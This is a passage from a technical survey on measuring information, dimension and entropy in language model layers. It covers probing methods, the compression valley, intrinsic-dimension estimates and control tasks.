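These results bear on privacy, since a company that stores activations is in effect storing the user's text. For judging a bottleneck, they mainly show that strict losslessness is too easy a test. If the arithmetic is exact, projecting any finite set of distinct vectors, of any dimension, onto a random line keeps them all distinct with probability one. By that standard, a one-dimensional bottleneck does as well as no bottleneck at all. A definition of "lossy" that separates good bottlenecks from bad ones must account for precision or for the decoder.

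### Compression at a fixed resolution

Conklin and colleagues, who found fitting and compression phases in a 7-billion-parameter language model, took the first option. The 2017 binning method needs too much memory for a model that large, so they used a softer version called the soft-entropy estimator. The estimator works as follows for each layer.

1. Rescale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
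2. Draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between each vector and each of them.
3. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε and apply a softmax, which turns them into 100 probabilities. The closest directions get the largest shares.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens in the sample and take the entropy of the average, H(Z).

I(X;Z) is H(Z) minus the weighted average of the entropies obtained by repeating the fourth step separately for each input token. I(Y;Z) is calculated the same way, using the following token instead of the input token. The results are averaged over layers and scaled so that 1 is the largest possible entropy. The temperature depends on the model's width and is about 0.005 at 4,096 dimensions.

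On this measure, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 models switched from expansion to compression roughly when their prediction error levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the expansion phase, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. The pattern also changed when Conklin and colleagues matched runs of three or four tokens instead of single tokens. The models then lost information about both the preceding and the following text, so compression also removed information useful for prediction.

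They compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Quantity measured in the model | Rank correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the following token, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

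The 47 models come from only six families, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases. The ratio had almost no relation to the benchmark for following instructions (0.07). Information about human preference did better than the ratio overall, which suggests that what a model keeps matters more than how efficiently it keeps it. Conklin and colleagues caution that the preferred answers in their data were often just the more correct ones.

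Nikolaou and colleagues call language models lossless, and Conklin and colleagues call them lossy. Both are right about what they measured. The soft-entropy estimator ignores vector length. Two vectors whose directions differ by much less than the temperature get almost the same 100 probabilities, so the estimator treats them as one. If training draws the vectors for a word's various uses closer together, H(Z) can fall while every prompt still has a distinct vector, as the binned estimate fell from 3 bits to 1 in the example above. SIPIT compares vectors at a far finer resolution and can still distinguish them.

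Neither resolution is inherently the right one. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 random directions as with 100, which is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the number of directions. But no later layer, probe or person extracts information from a model's activations by comparing them with random directions.

### Usable information

The other way to define loss is by what a particular decoder can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an intercepted message in cipher. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but it is almost useless to an analyst with limited computation and no key. The paper's measure, called V-information or usable information, includes the analyst's computational limits in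 its definition.

The first step is to choose a predictive family V, the set of allowed decoders, such as all logistic probes (linear probes with a softmax). Each decoder f takes a representation z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every label y. The family must include decoders that ignore z, so that the best decoder in V predicts at least as well with a representation as without one.

Next comes the uncertainty that remains for the best decoder in the family, as an average over examples:

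H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[z](y) ]

(Strictly this is an infimum, a limit that no single decoder need reach.) The same calculation with an empty input ∅ gives H_V(Y|∅), the uncertainty of a reader who sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions of a number, with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, it is the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance explained. It is never negative, and it is zero when Z and Y are independent. It also depends on the direction of prediction, as the arrow indicates. For example, a decoder with limited time can extract far more about a product from its two large prime factors than about the factors from the product, because multiplying is much easier than factoring.

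Usable information is also easier to measure. One trains the best decoder one can find in V and scores it on new examples, as probing already does. For families that are not too flexible, Xu and colleagues show that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. By contrast, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing 10% accuracy for true mutual information in their small noisy network would take 4 billion samples, and they used 4 million.

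Processing can raise usable information. For example, deciphering an encrypted message adds nothing to its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but makes it readable. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a feature can only make existing information easier to use. A bottleneck can therefore lower mutual information while raising usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse risk, where a representation holds plenty of information about a label but in a form too nonlinear for the intended decoder to use.

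*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next token. An older method gave the network the full list of log probabilities. The newer method first applies a lossless linear compression, which produces a linear transformation of the model's last hidden vector. In theory, the two inputs contain the same information. For a chat version of Llama 2, the network recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly from the compressed input, against 17.0% from the full list. The advantage was slight for the base version (27.0% against 26.6%) and reversed on one of the other test sets, so the format helped only in some cases.

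### Decoding the three codes

In the three-bit example, each code carries 1 bit about sentiment, and only the decoder limits how much of it is usable. The table gives the usable information for three families of decoders. A decoder in the single-cut family picks one entry of the code, splits its values at one point, and assigns a probability to each side.

| Code | Logistic probe | Single cut | Any decoder |
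|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Packed | 0.15 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Scrambled | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the packed code, sentiment switches back and forth as the number increases, but a logistic probe's predicted probability can only rise or only fall. The best such probe gives 0 an 18% chance of being positive and 7 an 82% chance, with the other numbers in between, and saves 0.15 bits. A single cut between 1 and 2 saves more, because every number below it is negative and two thirds of those above it are positive.

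The best logistic probe classifies four of the eight inputs correctly, which is no better than chance, while the single cut gets six. The logistic probe's predictions still contain some information, because its probabilities are far from 0.5 at the two ends, where it is right, and close to 0.5 in the middle, where it is wrong. From the same packed number, it extracts 1 bit about topic, 0.15 about sentiment and 0.03 about length, although the mutual information is 1 bit for all three.

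The logistic probe can extract no information about sentiment from the scrambled code, because a weighted sum of the code's two entries cannot test whether they match. Adding their product as a third input lets a weighted sum reproduce the sentiment exactly, which raises the probe's usable information from 0 to 1 bit. A later stage that kept only the comparison of the two entries would also raise usable information to 1 bit, even though it would halve the code's information about the input from 2 bits to 1.

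### Which decoder to allow

The result depends heavily on the family of probes, so the choice of family needs a justification. Alain and Bengio used linear probes, and many later researchers also preferred simple ones, reasoning that a powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so its success could not be attributed to the representation.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected that reasoning. If the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information, they argued, then its average loss in bits gives a lower bound:

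I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss

A better probe has a lower loss and brings the bound closer to the true value, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that if a language model such as BERT gives every sentence distinct vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They assumed this distinctness for BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved it for decoder-only models. Researchers can still ask how much information the context adds to the word alone. BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than context-free word embeddings in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's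 estimates were higher in all the languages tested, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues doubted that probing representations was well grounded, and called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the older distinction. The terms behind the bound above make it visible:

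loss = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + D

Here D is the average divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. A low loss needs both a representation that carries the information and a probe that has learned to read it. When two layers give different losses, the loss alone cannot tell us which of the two has changed. (Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.)

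Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but concluded that estimating mutual information was never the goal. A lookup table that assigns each sentence a unique whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors. Nobody would choose the numbers over the vectors, because BERT has already done processing that a decoder would otherwise have to do. Measures of usable information take that processing into account. In their account, the family V is a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property, and researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory.

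Their own experiments used linear probes with a softmax and reported results in bits. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, the probe's information about parts of speech beyond what a context-free word embedding provides was 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. That looks like a loss. But the comparison penalises the second layer for forgetting which word it was looking at. So they gave the probe the word embedding B together with the layer's vector and measured only the addition:

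I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z)

The figures became 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline came from information that was still available in the word embedding.

For a bottleneck, the outside reason is usually the component that reads its output. The image networks that Alain and Bengio studied end in a linear classifier, so a linear probe at the last layer has the same form as the network's own decoder. They attribute the steady rise of linear separability with depth to this final linear classifier. Halfway through the network, the decoder is the whole stack of remaining layers, which can usually extract more than a linear probe. A safety monitor that is a linear probe cannot use 85% of the sentiment information in the packed code, even if the rest of the network can recover all of it.

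## What dimension, rank and entropy show

To measure usable information, a researcher needs a variable, labelled examples and a decoder. Dimension, rank and entropy need only the activations, so they can be computed at every layer without first choosing a property to look for. They describe how many directions a set of representations occupies and how evenly, but not which properties of the input vary along those directions. Much of the recent disagreement about the middle layers of language models comes from treating the number of directions as if it identified those properties.

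### Counting directions

The simplest count is the width, the number of entries in the vector. It caps all the other counts, but the vectors may vary along far fewer directions. To find those directions, stack a set of representations as the rows of a matrix X. A singular value decomposition picks out perpendicular directions in order of importance, beginning with the one along which the rows have the largest total squared length. The singular value σ_j is the square root of that total for direction j, and each direction's share of the whole is

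p_j = σ_j² / Σ σ_i²

The rank of the matrix is the number of shares above zero. In real activations almost no share is exactly zero, so researchers prefer counts that give small shares less weight.

- The number of components for a set share of variance is the smallest k for which the first k shares add up to, say, 90%. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average vector first.
- Matrix entropy is H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j, which is low when a few directions dominate.
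- Effective rank turns that entropy back into a count, 2^H. (Definitions vary slightly between papers.)
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ p_j². Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the directions that matter.

If D directions have equal shares of the variance and the rest have none, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal D. They differ when the shares are uneven. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and a hundred others hold 0.1% each. The rank is 101, the effective rank is 2.2, the participation ratio is 1.2, and one component is enough to reach 90% of the variance. If the network encodes a review's sentiment along one of the hundred small directions, keeping only the largest component discards it. Variance measures how much the activations move, and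 a property that matters a great deal may move them very little.

Matrix entropy does not measure how many bits of information a code carries about the input. In the three-bit example, the label-only and packed codes carry different amounts of information, but both have a matrix entropy of 0 because each is a single number. Once its average is subtracted, the scrambled code has a matrix entropy of 1 bit because its two entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

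### Intrinsic dimension

Counts based on singular values can overstate how many numbers it takes to describe curved data. Points along a coiled wire need three principal components, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate each point. Intrinsic dimension is meant to count only the numbers needed, so it is one for the wire. The usual estimators infer it from the distances between neighbouring points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes three of these estimators, the simplest being the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN.

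1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁.
3. Sort the ratios. For each one, let F be the fraction of points whose ratio is no larger.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension d.

The method works because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d. If the points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, the fraction whose second-nearest neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the nearest is μ^(−d). For μ = 2, this is half the points on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so distance ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. A related estimator, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

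### One long vector

All the measures based on singular values share a weakness that a very small calculation brings out. Take a prompt of four tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Each direction has a share of 1/4, and the matrix entropy is 2 bits. Now multiply the first token's vector by 100. Its squared length becomes 10,000 out of a total of 10,003, so its share is 0.9997 and the others have about 0.0001 each:

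H ≈ −0.9997 log₂ 0.9997 − 3 × 0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 ≈ 0.0044 bits

| Measure (average not subtracted) | Before | After | After, omitting the long vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix entropy | 2 bits | 0.0044 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1.003 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.0006 | 3 |
| Components for 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Three of the four vectors have not changed, and the fourth has changed only in length, but the representation has collapsed to one dimension by every measure in the table. A probe on any of the three unchanged tokens would score the same as before. Most current transformers also rescale each token's vector to a standard size before it enters an attention or MLP block, which would undo the change and restore the 2 bits.

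### The compression valley

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured prompt entropy, the matrix entropy of the token vectors within a single prompt, at each layer of several language models. In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. This dip, which became known as the compression valley, was deeper in larger Pythia models. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, a bidirectional model, and the curve was flatter in Mamba, a recurrent model without attention.

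Skean and colleagues connected the entropy valley to the quality of the representations. They used each layer's output as a text embedding (one vector standing for a whole passage) and scored it on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. They explained this as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard noise and keep the features that tasks need. Results from image models partly supported this. Of five vision transformers, only AIM had both an entropy valley and its best accuracy at mid-depth. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

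In their own comparison, BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final layer, although BERT hardly compresses at all, so the advantage does not depend on a valley. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, the measures most strongly associated with task scores were curvature (how sharply the path from token to token turns) and two scores of how well embeddings survive small typing errors, rather than entropy. Because these data come from the layers of one model, any two measures that change steadily with depth will tend to correlate.

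A more specific explanation for the drop in entropy comes from Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In many language models a few entries of one token's vector, usually the marker that begins the text, grow to thousands of times the normal size. Researchers call these massive activations. Let M be the squared length of that token's vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and θ_i the angle between the start token and token i. Then the largest singular value satisfies

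σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is the average of cos²θ_i over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. The proof takes two steps. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that the rows can have along any single direction, so the amount along any particular direction is a lower bound. Choosing the start token's own direction gives M from that token and ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i from each of the others.

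With c = M/R, the top direction's share is therefore at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1), and the entropy of a matrix of rank r can be no greater than

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

In the four-token example, c is 3,333 and α is 0, and the bound gives exactly the 0.0044 bits calculated above. The effect is weaker in longer prompts. If the start token's norm (its length) is 100 times that of each of 999 other tokens, its direction is guaranteed a share of only 91%. But in the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, the start token's norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and in the middle layers of Pythia-410M the bound nearly matched the measured entropy.

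In each model, the spike appeared at the same layer whatever the text, and entropy fell at that layer. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the spike and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. To test whether the spike caused the drop in entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token in LLaMA3 8B. The start token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in stages, and they had to remove all of the stages to eliminate the drop in entropy. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently. Its start token has a large norm from the outset, and the early layers shrink the other tokens' norms.

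The start marker has no tokens before it, so in a decoder-only model its vector is the same for every prompt and contains no information about the text. When entropy is near zero in the valley, the direction that holds almost all the squared length therefore cannot distinguish one input from another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the middle layers preserve high-level context in a few dominant directions while discarding redundancy. That may be true of the remaining tokens, but neither the theorem nor the ablation is evidence for or against it.

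An observation by Skean and colleagues fits the same explanation. They measured entropy at separate points within each layer and found a marked drop only after the layer had added its output back to the residual stream. The rescaled vectors that the attention part reads, and the raw outputs of the attention and MLP parts, showed only mild compression. The collapse seems to occur mainly in the residual stream itself and much less in the vectors the layers read from it.

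Higher prompt entropy does not necessarily mean that a model preserves more context. Skean and colleagues drew that conclusion about Qwen 2.5-Math, a model with extra training on step-by-step mathematics, because its entropy was higher than its base model's. A smaller activation at the start token would also raise the entropy. Random tokens, which have no meaning to preserve, increased entropy in the early layers of Pythia-410M.

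### Are the compressed layers good at meaning?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger decoder-only models and again found the best scores in the middle, between 25% and 75% of depth, where they were 10 to 20% higher than in early and late layers. They also compared two decoders on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. A linear probe trained at each layer did best in that same middle range. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer directly to an intermediate vector, had flat accuracy until 40 to 60% of depth and then improved until the last layer. Both tests used the same questions and activations, so the late layers had put existing information about the answers into the form that the output layer uses, rather than adding information.

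Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) viewed the middle layers much less favourably in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They studied how far representations reflect wording (lexical content) rather than meaning in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to recover each input token from its own vector. The probe's accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest point around mid-depth, partly recovered, and declined again near the end.

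On MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence-similarity tasks, scores rose from the early layers, dipped or stalled at about 40 to 60% of depth, and then recovered. The best results usually came in the last few layers, though not always the very last. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering generally improved. Rizwan and colleagues describe the model at its entropy minimum as "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful." The pattern across layers counts against the idea that the middle layers replaced information about wording with information about meaning, because semantic scores should then have been highest where token identity was hardest to recover.

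They also ran a test in which wording and meaning conflict. Each item has a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words but changes the meaning. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When embeddings were averaged over tokens, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers. The two specialised embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute such as colour, or swapped who did what to whom.

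Such errors also affect tools in use, such as BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing its representations with those of a reference text. In 64% of cases, the genuine summary scored no higher than a passage that was full of the right words but was not a summary.

The findings about the middle layers conflict less than they appear to. A range of 25 to 75% of depth is wide enough to include a good layer on either side of a dip at 40 to 60%, and an average over 32 tasks can hide a dip that affects only some kinds of task. All three groups found that the final layer is often not the best source of embeddings. But the claim that middle layers beat late ones by 10 to 20% is inconsistent with peaks in the last few layers. The groups used mostly different models, and nobody has yet run both protocols on the same models.

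Compression does not seem to determine whether a model is strong or weak at mid-depth. One of the embedding models, a version of Gemma 3 altered so that every token can attend to every other, had the mid-depth weakness even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. BERT had the mid-depth strength without the compression. If the entropy drop comes mostly from one token that is the same in every prompt, it's not surprising that the drop can accompany good embeddings in some models and poor ones in others.

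### A peak in the same layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the intermediate layers of language models. They fed 20-word sequences from books, web text and Wikipedia to five models of about 7 billion parameters, took the vector of the last token in each sequence, and used Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 such vectors at a time. The estimates were in the tens, far below the models' width of 4,096. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to 23.

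Untrained models had no peak in dimension, and shuffling the words of each corpus greatly reduced it. Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes at each layer. As the dimension rose, these probes became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length or whether it contained a given word. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, incoherent sentences and events in an implausible order reached or approached its maximum during the peak, then stayed about level. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxic language followed the same pattern. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the starting layer and prediction error, though this rests on only fifteen combinations of model and corpus.

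This study and the ablation above both include LLaMA3 8B, and its middle layers are nearly one-dimensional by one measure and at their most high-dimensional by the other. These results can both be true because they describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one prompt, including the start token. The intrinsic dimension in Cheng and colleagues' experiment compares the last tokens of many prompts and leaves out the start token.

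| Study | Vectors compared | Dimension or entropy at mid-depth | Task results at mid-depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Tokens within a prompt | Falls in decoder-only models | Better than the final layer |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Tokens within a prompt | Falls | Best for embeddings, poor for generation |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Tokens within a prompt | Falls in most models | Weak for wording and for several semantic tasks |
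| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of different prompts | Rises to a peak | Syntactic and semantic probes near their best |

The choice between linear and curved measures does not explain the contrast. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) computed matrix entropy for the last tokens of 10,000 prompts in three language models. It rose in the early layers and fell later, much like the intrinsic dimension estimates. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio of last-token vectors from sentences in nine languages also rose towards the middle layers of a Llama3 model. A comparison across prompts is usually more relevant for judging a bottleneck, because a task is scored on whether the network can tell different inputs apart.

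Cheng and colleagues and Rizwan and colleagues both find that the middle layers hold wording in a form that is hard to recover, and that it becomes easier to recover in later layers. Their results on meaning differ, because the probes stay near their best where the embedding scores dip. The kind of decoder may explain some of this difference. Retrieval and similarity tasks compare whole vectors, so every direction that varies affects the score, while a trained probe can ignore irrelevant directions. That would not explain the dip in the classification tasks, which also use trained classifiers.

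Joshi and colleagues extended the last-token approach to multiple-choice questions in 28 models. The intrinsic dimension of the MLP outputs again rose and then fell, and in most models it peaked close to the layer where logit-lens predictions first became confident. The trend was more gradual in the residual stream. Researchers comparing such curves therefore need to check where in the layer each one was measured.

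### What the neighbour-based estimates track

The peak may not be a peak in intrinsic dimension at all. Schulte and Rügamer start from the fact that nearly every layer in common use is Lipschitz, which means that it can stretch the distance between two inputs by no more than some fixed factor L (attention satisfies this as long as its inputs are bounded):

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

A function of this kind can bend a line, stretch it or crush it to a point, but it cannot turn the line into a surface. The true intrinsic dimension therefore provably never increases from one layer to the next. Yet TwoNN and Gride estimates rise through the early layers of both image and language models. These estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions, but a constant bias cannot explain the rise because it would preserve the direction of change.

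A language model has a finite vocabulary, so prompts of limited length produce only finitely many points at each layer, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

The estimates nonetheless form consistent patterns across independently trained models, so they must reflect something. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rose in the early layers because near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1. If a typical point has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the ratio is 2 and TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 1. If both distances increase by 10, the ratio becomes 12/11 and the estimate rises to about 8, whereas doubling both distances would leave it unchanged. Since the estimates also followed matrix entropy closely, they propose reading them as a sign of how widely variance is spread over linear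 directions.

The proof does not invalidate what Cheng and colleagues observed. True dimension is a limit as distances shrink to zero, and no real dataset has points that close together. They picked a neighbourhood size at which their estimates were stable, and at that scale a cloud of separate points can behave like a surface of ten or twenty dimensions. The binned estimates of mutual information in the debate over the compression phase depended on resolution in the same way. The link between the peak and the probe scores is an empirical finding, and it still holds if the measured quantity is called dimension at a chosen scale rather than true dimension.

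Sample size causes a more mundane error. Chun and colleagues show that when P inputs and Q neurons are sampled from a much larger population with true participation ratio γ, the usual estimate is roughly

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The approximation assumes centred data, vectors of similar length, and large P, Q and γ. For a model of width 4,096 and a true value of 100, it predicts an estimate of 81 from 483 sentences and 32 from 48. In their Llama3 experiment, the uncorrected estimates were far too low but kept the overall shape of the curve across layers, so comparing the layers of one model on one sample is safer than comparing numbers between papers. Their corrected estimator leaves out terms in which the same input or neuron is counted twice. Noise can make TwoNN overestimate the dimension, as it did by a wide margin in their simulated noisy data.

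### A change of basis that leaves the model alone

A network's behaviour doesn't determine the axes of its residual stream. If every vector in the stream is rotated and the reverse rotation is built into the weights that read from it, the model gives the same outputs. A measurement of the model should therefore give the same value before and after the rotation.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applied this test to parallel analysis, a popular way of deciding how many principal components to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles the values in each column of the data independently, which destroys the correlations between columns, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data would produce. Consider data that vary along a single direction with variance 1. If that direction lies along one axis, there are no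 correlations to destroy, so the shuffled data have the same variance as the original and the method keeps no components. If the data are rotated by 45 degrees, so that the direction lies diagonally between two axes, shuffling leaves a variance of about 1/2 along each axis. The original variance exceeds this, so the method keeps one component.

Karasan rotated the internal representations of five language models in five ways each and confirmed that their outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. In a control experiment that left the singular values exactly unchanged, the number of selected components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages of text. Across the main experiment, the median change was 2 components, against a median original count of 39. The count fed into a score for whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer, and in the median comparison, 26% of those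 yes-or-no decisions flipped. Repeating the random shuffles without a rotation flipped none of 1,200.

Two alternative scores depended only on the inner products between vectors, which rotation preserves. One kept the smallest set of principal components that explained 90% of the variance. Both scores changed by less than 0.0000001 under rotation and distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well. Matrix entropy, effective rank, the participation ratio and the neighbour-based estimators also pass this test, because rotation does not change singular values or distances.

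Like rotations, some rescalings don't change the function a network computes, but they can change the matrix entropy of its activations. In an MLP with ReLU neurons, for example, one can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by 100 and divide its output weights by 100. If four such neurons each respond to a different quarter of the inputs, and do so equally strongly, their activations have a matrix entropy of 2 bits. Rescaling one of them this way lowers the entropy to 0.0044 bits, as in the four-token example.

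### Narrowing the middle layers on purpose

If near-zero entropy at mid-depth meant that the middle layers were wider than necessary, a network should be able to work with narrower ones. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Variable-Width Transformers* by training language models whose layers narrow to 0.3 times the standard width at three quarters of the depth and then widen again. At 2 billion parameters, the narrowest layer is 480 numbers wide, compared with 1,600 for every layer of the standard model. Both versions had the same total number of parameters, so the first and last layers of the new design were wider than usual.

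The narrowed models had a lower prediction error at every size.

| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrowed middle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

Training the largest model took 2.5% less computation, and its average layer was 10.9% narrower, which saves memory when the model runs. At 500 million parameters, Wu and colleagues also tried models that were widest in the middle, and models that only widened or only narrowed with depth, but none did as well. They had expected the models with wide middles to do best, because researchers often associate the middle layers with meaning.

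The residual stream stays wide in this design, so the design is not a strict bottleneck. A narrow layer reads and writes only the first part of each vector. The remaining coordinates bypass it unchanged, and later, wider layers read them again. The middle layers do less processing per token, but the network does not have to compress all it has learned about a token into 480 numbers.

The bypass also makes the entropy results harder to interpret. In the standard 2-billion-parameter model, normalised matrix entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, while in the narrowed model it stayed higher from the bottleneck to the end. Wu and colleagues see the higher entropy as a remedy for collapsed representations, but they measured the whole wide stream, including the coordinates that bypass the narrow layers. A less extreme start token could also raise the entropy. The lower loss is stronger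 evidence than the higher entropy that the new allocation of width is efficient.

Two variants at 500 million parameters removed the bypass. One discarded the unused coordinates and filled them with zeros when the layers widened again, and its best configuration reached a loss of 3.124. The other learned to predict the missing coordinates from the narrow vector and reached 3.150. The version with the bypass reached 3.099, and the constant-width model 3.138. Removing the bypass therefore lost some of the gain over the constant-width model in the first variant and all of it in the second, which suggests that the coordinates that skip the narrow layers carry information that later layers use.

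## Probe accuracy at the bottleneck

When Wu and colleagues removed the bypass around their narrow layers, the model's loss rose, so the later layers must have been using something that no longer reached them. The rise in loss alone does not show what that was. To test whether a bottleneck keeps a particular variable, researchers train one probe on the representation before it and another on the one after it, then compare their accuracy on new examples.

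Suppose the first probe predicts 92% of sentiment labels correctly and the second predicts 80%. The bottleneck may have discarded information about sentiment, or it may have kept that information in a form the second probe can't decode. The second probe may also do worse because it has fewer inputs. And the 92% may be too high if the first probe memorised facts about its training examples that have little to do with how the network represents sentiment.

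### Control tasks

Memorising is easiest to see in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector can memorise one tag per word and score well, even if the network computes nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn a task on its own. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. No language model can have learned these tags beforehand. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag, which it can do only for words that appeared in its training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus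 its accuracy on this control task.

The results for the first contextual layer of ELMo were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does nearly as well on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not help (selectivity was 4.1). Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better.

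The most selective probe is not always the right one. Hewitt and Liang tuned both nonlinear probes and simpler bilinear ones for selectivity, but the nonlinear probes were still more accurate at finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. They concluded that the bilinear probes cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

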